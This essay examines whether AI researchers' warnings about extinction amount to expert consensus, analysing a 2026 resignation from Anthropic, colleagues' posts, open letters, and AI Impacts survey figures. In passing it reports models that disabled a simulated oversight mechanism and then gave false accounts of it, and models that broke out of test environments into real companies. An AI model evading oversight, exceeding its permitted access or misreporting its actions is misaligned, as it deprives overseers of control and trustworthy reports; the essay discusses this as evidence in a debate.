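# Do AI researchers' warnings about alignment represent expert consensus?

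## What would count as an expert consensus on AI risk?

Some of the researchers who build the most capable AI systems have warned that these systems could escape human control and kill everyone. The warning reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues publicly agreed with him. Others called the warning marketing, as Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) did. Outsiders who cannot check the technical arguments will want to know whether these researchers speak for their field. That depends on which of their statements are meant and who counts as part of the field.

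Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines it a little more broadly to include human values and norms, and notes that the humans may be developers, users or society as a whole. The hard case is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because people may no longer be able to check its work. Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are those that train the most capable general models.

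Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. P(doom) is the informal name for one person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. It is a judgement rather than a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts his own figure at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that leaves everyone alive.

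### Five claims in one warning

A warning about AI can contain any of five claims, and people who repeat it often run them together:

1. AI could cause human extinction.
2. The probability that it will is at least some stated figure.
3. Nobody yet has an adequate method for aligning superintelligence.
4. Research on AI safety should get more priority than it does.
5. Companies should slow down the development of frontier AI.

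Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was one of the two colleagues who backed Coxon, made the first three claims. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The best-known public statement is mainly about claim 4. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it in May 2023 with the signatures of hundreds of researchers and executives. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It assumes that there is a risk and gives no probability. A letter of July 2026 came closer to claim 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for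 tools to slow automated AI development deliberately, which is a little different from calling for a slowdown.

Claim 2 entails claim 1, provided the figure is above zero. The claims are otherwise logically independent. Someone can accept claim 3 and still give a tiny probability of extinction because she expects nobody to build superintelligence this century. Someone else can give a high probability and reject claim 3 because he expects the danger to come from people using obedient AI to make weapons. Claim 4 does not require a high probability, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million. Claim 5 requires the most extra premises, for instance that rivals would slow down too and that the reduction in risk would outweigh the downsides of delay.

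A hypothetical university researcher who works on machine translation might put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 2%. She believes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and she would welcome more funding for the problem. But she opposes a slowdown because she expects less careful companies to take the lead and thinks safety researchers need strong models to study. A pollster would count her as alarmed if he asked whether AI might end humanity, but not if he asked whether the chance is 10% or more. She would not sign a petition for a pause.

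Claim 2 can mean many things depending on the figure, the period and the outcome, so it is easy to overstate how much researchers agree on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. It cites the 2023 statement, which concerns how much priority the risk should get; a personal estimate of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive; and a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but since most respondents gave a chance below 10%, it is also evidence against a consensus that the danger is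 that high.

### Majorities, near-unanimity and shared evidence

In the loosest sense, consensus means a majority. Condorcet's jury theorems, a set of mathematical results about voting, show roughly that a majority view is some evidence of the truth if the people who hold it are more often right than wrong and form their views independently. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports the standard worry that it is unclear which real cases meet these conditions. The first condition is almost impossible to check for views about extinction, because nobody has a record of right and wrong answers on that question.

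Near-unanimity is closer to what people mean by a scientific consensus. The historian Naomi Oreskes looked for it on climate change by classifying the abstracts of papers on the subject, and found none that took the sceptical position. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker requires complete agreement among the experts. Miller objects that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing something, the chance that all 100 believe it is only about 0.6% (0.95^100), while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. There is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists deny it, because research, treatment and teaching all proceed on that basis. No particular probability of human extinction from AI has comparable acceptance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun shared a Turing Award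 with Hinton and Bengio, so he is hard to dismiss as a marginal dissenter.

In a stricter sense, consensus depends on how people came to agree. Steve Fuller, who also studies the social side of knowledge, calls a consensus essential when a group settles on a view using shared standards of evidence, and accidental when each person reaches the same view for their own reasons. His model of accidental consensus is a random group of people answering a survey. They may understand the question differently, and the pollster can change the result by rewording it. The distinction matters for AI because much of what is known about expert opinion on extinction comes from surveys.

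Experts can also negotiate a consensus, as climate scientists did through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) urges a leading machine-learning conference to do the same by finding common ground, such as support for better measurement tools, among people who disagree on fundamentals. The results can be useful but narrow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers what safety researchers should work on, which is close to claim 4. A person could endorse every item on such an agenda and hold almost any view about the probability of extinction.

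### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

If nearly everyone in some expert population accepted one of the five claims, an outsider would have a reason to accept it too if knowledge were the best explanation of the agreement, as Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). Other explanations have to be ruled out first. The group may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch. Something may be misleading everyone. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, researchers agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, and Barry Marshall resorted to infecting himself with the bacteria that do cause them to challenge that view. Or the members may have reasons for agreeing that are unrelated to truth. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on radiation that hid major disagreements among them about safe levels, partly because they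 feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

Miller sets three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make these explanations unlikely. One is social calibration, which means that the parties use words in the same sense and accept the same basic standards of evidence. His example of failure is the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, where the consensus document left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. A joint declaration that AI might bring doom could fail in the same way if half the signatories meant extinction and half meant that people would survive but no longer be in charge.

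To meet the condition, AI researchers would have to agree on the outcome, the period, and whether the estimate assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. They would also have to agree on what counts as evidence, which is harder. Bengio and colleagues describe one set of laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Researchers may disagree about whether this is an early version of the catastrophe or a model doing what the instruction encouraged, in a setting where people caught it.

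Calibration is compatible with some disagreement. Physicists who disagree about the interpretation of quantum mechanics all use the same mathematics, and Miller would limit their consensus to what the mathematics covers. The *International AI Safety Report* is a looser example. Its contributors differ on how severe the risks may become, but they largely agree that capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected and that current methods of managing the risks are insufficient.

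Miller's requirement of "apparent consilience of evidence" is that several different kinds of evidence all seem to support the view, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. This guards against counting one argument many times. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that if a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement deserves no more credence than the guru does. Similarly, if a thousand researchers all took their view from the same book, their agreement would add little support beyond the case made in the book.

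Evidence on claim 3 would include experiments, incidents outside the laboratory, and theoretical work on how training goes wrong. Some of this exists. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic colleague who backed Coxon, pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. But Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI maintain that more powerful models seem to be better at following users' intentions most of the time, which seems to point the other way. A consensus on claim 3 would have to account for both kinds of evidence. I think any forecaster would grant that claim 2 is harder to support with evidence, since no experiment yields a probability of extinction and the case for any given figure is mostly argument.

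The remaining condition, social diversity, is the one that agreement among company researchers most obviously fails to meet. Miller asks the reader to imagine that studies of several kinds all find passive smoking harmless, and then to imagine learning that tobacco companies supported every one of them. The funding would then explain the agreement better than knowledge does. Anthropic's researchers share an employer, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion when Coxon resigned. Whether such an interest favors warnings or reassurance is a separate question. Tobacco companies stood to gain from a finding that their product was safe, whereas critics of the AI companies have to argue that the companies gain from fear that their product is deadly.

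To meet the condition, a view would have to be accepted among academics without company funding, government scientists, researchers in different countries, and people who had no fear of AI before they studied the question. Miller also wants diversity because it guards against influences nobody has thought of, as random assignment does in a drug trial. Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of science, replies that more rigorous methods of assessing evidence can guard against these influences, and that too much diversity interferes with those methods. He may well be right about medicine, but researchers on AI risk have no comparable methods, so the make-up of the group matters more.

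Agreement that fails these tests may still be correct. Miller states that the failure only removes the consensus as a reason for belief, and the researchers' own arguments may still be good. A lack of consensus behind the warnings would not show that AI is safe.

### Whom to count

At least four groups could be considered the experts. Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences are a large group and fairly easy to sample. They know how the systems work, but many of them study problems with little connection to catastrophic risk. Company researchers can see more, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, as Bengio and colleagues note. Safety specialists, whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, know the arguments best, but worry about the danger is an obvious reason to enter the field, so some of their agreement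 may predate their research. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, are practiced at putting numbers on uncertain events, but not on events like an AI catastrophe, and they may know much less about the technology.

Whether there is a consensus can depend on who counts as an expert. In an invented example, 30% of 1,000 paper authors and 90% of 50 safety specialists accept some claim. The specialists are nearly unanimous, but only 345 of all 1,050 people, about a third, accept the claim.

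Real studies involve the same choice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Among those whose type of employer was recorded, 44.9% worked at universities and 4.0% (nine people) at frontier AI companies. The results are some evidence of what specialists in AI risk think, but very little evidence of what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think.

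Levels of agreement can differ widely between surveys even when the wording is identical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in a July 2023 poll, compared with roughly 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither group is expert, and the difference in dates may explain part of the gap.

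The five claims also call for different populations of experts. Bengio and colleagues divide the danger of losing control into whether AI systems acquire the necessary capabilities, whether they tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and whether people deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to do so. Paper authors and company researchers know most about capabilities, and safety specialists study harmful tendencies. Deployment depends on how businesses and governments behave, where training in machine learning helps less. Claim 3 describes the state of a technical field, so safety specialists and company researchers are well placed to judge it. The forecasters' skill counts for more on claim 2. Claim 5 involves weighing a risk against lost benefits and the reactions of rivals, so even if every AI researcher accepted it, a good part of their agreement would be political judgement.

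## What have AI company researchers warned about, and how many agree?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI and the cycle repeats. The announcement had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026).

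In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. The belief he attributes to the people building AI is claim 1, that extinction is possible, with a date added. He gave no probability, so he did not make claim 2. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes a later post in which he made a version of claim 5, that development should slow down, writing that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also came close to claim 3, that nobody has an adequate method for aligning superintelligence, when he asked fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training one "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

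The posts contain no new evidence about the danger. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, pointed out that Coxon revealed no non-public information about either company, and Forlini wanted to see emails or specific incidents. Stanciuc explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure on it and thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He did not call the work fake. The posts are therefore useful to an outsider mainly as testimony about what people in the labs think, though Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after only roughly four months (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026).

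Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied within an hour and a half to Coxon's post about what AI developers believe, writing "Jacob is correct here". He endorsed only part of Coxon's case. He was not replying to the post that accused Anthropic of irresponsibility, and he added that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best" and did not mention a ban.

The warnings also cover different periods. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, whereas Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the next ten years, to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may well expect more of the danger to come early, but he did not say so. Axios nevertheless introduced the Anthropic researchers together as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

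Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his statement that it has none is strong evidence for claim 3, at least for Anthropic. His job gives him much less of an advantage in estimating the probability of extinction.

### What the other researchers claimed

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by nine AI researchers and executives, including Coxon and Hubinger, under a headline about experts warning that AI could kill us all "very soon". The posts are more varied than the headline suggests. The table below sorts some of the main statements from that month by the five claims.

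| Researcher | Role | Claims made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | 1, 2 (above 10% within a decade) and 3 |
| Samuel Marks | Scalable oversight lead, Anthropic | 1, as something AI developers believe |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic; formerly at Google DeepMind | 3, about self-improving AI |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic; works on safety | 1, by implication |
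| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | None outright |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026 | 1, as something many researchers believe |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | 1 and 2 (at least 10%) |

Wolfe's post fits the headline worst. He wrote that he did not know his probabilities "on literal extinction", but he thought that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways and that, at the current "frankly terrifying pace", people would be lucky to avoid them all. That is a serious warning, but he might not have answered a survey question asking for a probability of extinction.

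Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% higher chance that "we make it out of this situation alive". The 1% is a change in the odds, so his estimate of the danger could be 5% or 80%. He was mainly answering the accusation that such fears are marketing.

Wang wrote that there is "not yet a viable scientific plan" to deal with the risks of recursively self-improving AI. This is close to Hubinger's point about superintelligence, but slightly narrower. Marks, who studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within the next few years. His claim is easier to accept than Coxon's because "similarly bad outcomes" includes disasters that leave people alive.

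Only Hubinger and Nanda gave figures. Nanda called a 10% chance "ridiculously high" in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, rather than in reply to Coxon. Reuters reported on the video three weeks after the resignation, and The Jerusalem Post published the story as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The story gives no period for Nanda's estimate, so it is unclear whether he and Hubinger agree. Palisade made the videos to help worried people reach the public, so they are not evidence of how common the worry is.

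Fewer people made claim 5. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted that the labs should slow down, according to paddo. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, told Reuters that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". But Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote a few hours before Coxon's post that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

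### Did anyone at the companies disagree?

Paddo attributes the reach of Coxon's posts to the replies, and summarizes them as "Nobody Senior Said He Was Wrong". That seems roughly right about the danger, but senior people did disagree with him about the remedy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But in an essay on pacing AI development published a day earlier, Amodei had specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon's temporary ban would halt at least some of it.

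The better-known rejections came from people who are not researchers at these companies. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company, called the episode a "psy op", Ough reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026). A senior Pentagon official also dismissed the warning, according to Constantin.

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, had a more technical objection. He told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the break-ins by AI models so far "have generally been security incidents", which better security practice could address. He declined to predict the future and thought alignment looked much harder than his own work, so his objection was more to what the incidents show than to claim 3. Anthropic itself has wavered on this question. In July it attributed three break-ins by its Claude models mainly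 to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

Some company researchers see very little danger. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, puts the risk below 0.01%. Researchers with similar views who still work at a lab had little reason to publicly dispute a departing colleague's warnings, so the small number of rebuttals is only weak evidence that the rest of the staff agreed.

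### Two open letters

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a milder statement, appeared on 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, with the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The count had passed 1,200 by the next day, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and stood at 1,386 in September.

The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, the signatories see a "real risk" that AI capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Governments and companies may then want more time, but competition discourages any one company or country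 from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once.

Some of the most senior people in the industry signed the letter. They include Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google.

But Nolan notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her after talking to many of them that "they don't want a pause". They want the means to slow down later if they need to. That is a preparatory step towards claim 5, and someone who thinks a slowdown today would be a mistake could still sign the letter. The letter gives no probability of catastrophe and does not contain the word "extinction".

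The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave a stronger warning, naming extinction, but proposed a weaker response. Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing committed them to claim 4, but not to a budget, a law or any change at their own companies.

In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote the statement and mention that senior researchers widely endorsed it. In the next sentence they give their own view, that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. They do not attribute this view to the signatories, but a hurried reader could easily think that Hinton and Bengio had endorsed it by signing the statement.

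The 2023 statement is also more than three years old. People signed it about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when AI did far less of the labs' own research. It is good evidence that extinction was a respectable worry among leading researchers by then, but weak evidence of what any of them think now. Because both academics and executives could sign it, it never measured opinion inside the companies.

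### What share of staff signed?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that *Pacing the Frontier* showed "strong consensus" across rival companies. It shows that people at several rivals agree, but we would need to know how many people could have signed to tell whether most of their colleagues do too.

The share of researchers who signed is hard to calculate because it is unclear whom to count. Dragan and several other signatories give their employer as Google, not Google DeepMind. Google's parent company and Meta together employ well over 200,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with training frontier models. John Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a start-up, so the eligible companies include more than the four or five largest. Some signatories, such as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, are not researchers, so dividing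 the total number of signatories by the number of researchers would overstate the share of researchers who signed.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of pool. The pool sizes below are assumed for the arithmetic and are not estimates of any company's headcount.

| Assumed number who could have signed | Share at launch (1,171) | Share by September (1,386) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 23% | 28% |
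| 10,000 | 12% | 14% |
| 20,000 | 6% | 7% |
| 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the people who could have signed in September did not. The signatories would be a majority only if fewer than 2,772 people had been eligible, which is implausible for the companies involved, even counting only technical staff.

The lack of a signature doesn't show that someone disagreed. If 10,000 people could have signed and every signature was sincere, the share who supported the request at launch could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. Some of those who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, and some may have supported the aim but distrusted the US government to pursue it. Others may have agreed with Irving that companies should simply slow down and found the request too timid, yet the count doesn't distinguish them from people who think the whole worry is silly.

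The signatures are also ambiguous because people signed for different reasons. Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, and the published ones vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, stressed that AI agents can now find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned for "the liberties of the free world". Schulman wanted to establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. Someone who worries about cyberattacks but gives extinction no serious chance could have signed the same text as Gao, so the letter does not establish even a minimum for the share of staff who accept claim 2.

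Signature counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and employees may find it easier to sign a letter, or harder to avoid signing, when their boss has signed it.

### What insiders report about their colleagues

Coxon and Wang give some idea of how many researchers agree, despite the missing number, by describing what the people around them think. Wang, who has worked at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view is "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Turner wrote that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone. A researcher who had recently left a top AI company told CNN, in a story that Slashdot excerpts, that "a majority would say there's some chance of it killing everyone".

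Reports like these are testimony from a sample that nobody designed, but they have value because insiders hear conversations that outsiders do not. Only an insider could assert, as Coxon does, that senior people are more frightened in private than in public. The witnesses come from three rival companies and broadly agree. Coxon's report deserves some extra weight because he worked on making models more capable, and so presumably worked with people who had not joined to work on safety. This pattern would be hard to explain if the fear were confined to a few eccentrics or invented by a publicity department.

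These reports are weak evidence of how many people share the fear, though. People know their own team and friends best, and several of those reporting worked on safety. Turner wrote that it was "literally my day job" to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, so many of the researchers he talked to were probably doing the same job. Hubinger, Marks, Wang and Thomas all work at Anthropic and may have had the same colleagues in mind. If so, an outsider learns little more from their four reports than from one.

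The wording is also vague. "Common" could mean a fifth of one's peers or four fifths. A majority who see "some chance" of extinction would include everyone who puts it at one in a thousand, so the remark to CNN is much less dramatic than it sounds. It supports claim 1 but is compatible with almost any view on claim 2.

CNN found that dozens of people in the industry publicly backed Coxon, but it is hard to tell from this how many share his fear without knowing how willing people are to speak up. Assuming again that the companies employ 10,000 relevant people, a round figure of 50 supporters could mean that 5% share his fear and one in ten of those posted about it, or that half share it and one in a hundred of those posted.

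Marks's report that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is the most testable of these. The seniority of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* is only weak evidence for it, because the letter does not measure concern, and organisers and journalists put famous names first. A lab could check the claim by anonymously asking all its staff one question about a specific outcome within a specific period, then breaking down the answers by seniority and team.

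## What probability of extinction do AI researchers give?

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers anonymously about how likely a catastrophe is. It selected them by their publications, not their employer, so the results describe the wider field and not just the labs. Its latest published answers date from October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and almost three years before Coxon resigned. The best-known result is a median of 5%, meaning that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. The questions covered both extinction and other outcomes that are about as bad, so this figure is not strictly a probability of extinction.

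*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the researchers gave their answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had already released a preprint with the same title, so an article that cites a 2024 survey and a 2025 survey may be counting the same 2,778 people twice.

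### Who took the survey

The team tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), where most machine-learning research appears. It collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them and got answers from 2,778 people, or 15% of those whose addresses worked. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 15 minutes. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to limit how much people's fears about AI influenced who took part.

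The respondents do AI research, but few specialize in its dangers. Only 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Some work in industry, but the sample would be a poor guide to opinion at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Every respondent got a general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI and then one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. Each group is therefore a fair sample of all the respondents, and any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. The design has confused some readers, because only 655 people answered the version about the next 100 years, which can look as if three quarters of the respondents refused to. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains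 that the others got a different version and that 95% of all respondents answered one of the three.

AI Impacts had asked nearly identical questions in 2016 and in the summer of 2022. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, drawn from a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added the other four venues, which could have made its results hard to compare with earlier rounds, but people who had published at the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample.

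### Four questions about catastrophe

For the general question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. In the survey, this term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

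The three extinction questions do not include that assumption. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and names the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (shown as "[outcome]" in the table). They differ only in the cause and the time period.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
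| "future AI advances causing" [outcome] | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" [outcome] | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" [outcome] "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median answer was 10% for loss of control but 5% for the broader question. This is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But the difference between the answers is smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them give at least 10%. That share was 47% on the broader question and 51% on the loss-of-control question, and with groups of this size a difference of four percentage points could plausibly be chance. The medians therefore don't show that researchers think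 the risk doubles when a question mentions control.

AI Impacts concludes more cautiously from the four questions that the typical respondent puts the overall risk at 5% or more, whichever question they were asked. A 5% risk over the next 100 years implies at least a 5% risk over all time, and a 5% risk from one cause implies at least a 5% risk from all causes combined.

None of the survey's questions covers extinction alone. Suppose one researcher gives 1% to everyone dying and 4% to people surviving permanently under the control of machines, while another gives 5% to everyone dying and 0% to that kind of survival. Both should answer 5%. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that the survey cannot distinguish these two views, and that extinction may be the smaller part of what respondents had in mind, since some of them wrote in other kinds of disaster. She combined the outcomes to include futures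 that are effectively the end of humanity even if some humans are left. That is reasonable for deciding how much to worry, but quoting 5% as the chance that AI kills everyone ignores the other outcomes included in the question.

The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the next ten years, while one of the survey's four questions covers 100 years and the other three set no time limit. A respondent who gave 10% could easily think that Hubinger is far too pessimistic, so giving at least 10%, as 38% to 51% did, does not amount to agreeing with him.

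### Median and mean

Newspapers sometimes report a much higher figure from the same survey because they use the mean instead of the median. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 16.2%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried researcher answers 15% instead of 65%, the mean falls to 6.2% and the median stays at 5%.

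The real answers are similarly distributed, with many low figures and a minority of very high ones. On the general question, the median was 5% and the mean was 9%. Grace and colleagues show the means for the three extinction questions only in a chart, but *Expert Opinion*, an online summary of such surveys, gives them as 9% to 19.4%, depending on the wording.

The median and the mean suit different purposes. The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. The mean is more suitable when someone has to act on the answers. If you decided to adopt the view of a randomly chosen respondent, your probability of catastrophe before learning whose view it was would be the mean. But this assumes that the person who answered 65% is no more likely to be mistaken than the person who answered 1%, which nobody has shown. The median and the share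 of respondents above some threshold are more useful for judging whether the field agrees with the warnings.

| Possible headline | Does the survey support it? |
| --- | --- |
| The typical AI researcher sees at least a 5% risk of extinction or something similar | Yes |
| AI researchers put the risk at almost one in five | Only as the highest of several means; the typical answer was much lower |
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk | Yes for loss of control (51%), but on the other questions it was 38% to 47% |
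| Most AI researchers think good outcomes are more likely than bad | Yes (68%), if machines come to outperform people at every task |
| Most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity | No |

### Optimists who see a danger

The fourth headline comes from adding up each person's answers to the general question. For 68% of respondents, the two good outcomes together were more likely than the two bad ones. These optimists overlap with the worried respondents, since 48% of them also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

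Of all respondents, 68% were optimists on balance, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of disaster. They made up about a third of the whole sample. Since 58% of all respondents gave disaster at least a 5% chance, more than half of that group were optimists. The pessimists were also uncertain, since 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

For instance, a respondent might give 20% to an extremely good future, 40% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 15% to a bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one. She counts towards both the 68% and the 58%. A journalist could accurately quote her as evidence that researchers are hopeful or that they fear the end of humanity.

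The survey is fairly strong evidence that researchers widely accept claim 1, that AI could cause human extinction, although the outcome it asked about was vague. Of the respondents, 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at least that many did not rule out disaster. Whether the survey supports claim 2 depends on the probability used as the threshold. A majority gave at least 5%, but only one of the four questions had a majority giving at least 10%.

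### Changes since 2016, and differences within the field

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI were released during that period. Respondents had lost some optimism earlier, as the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, where it remained in 2023. These results therefore do not support the claim that researchers grew steadily more afraid of catastrophe, at least up to 2023.

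The 2022 extinction figures deserve less weight than the later ones because only 149 people answered the broad question and 162 the one about control. The medians were the same as in 2023.

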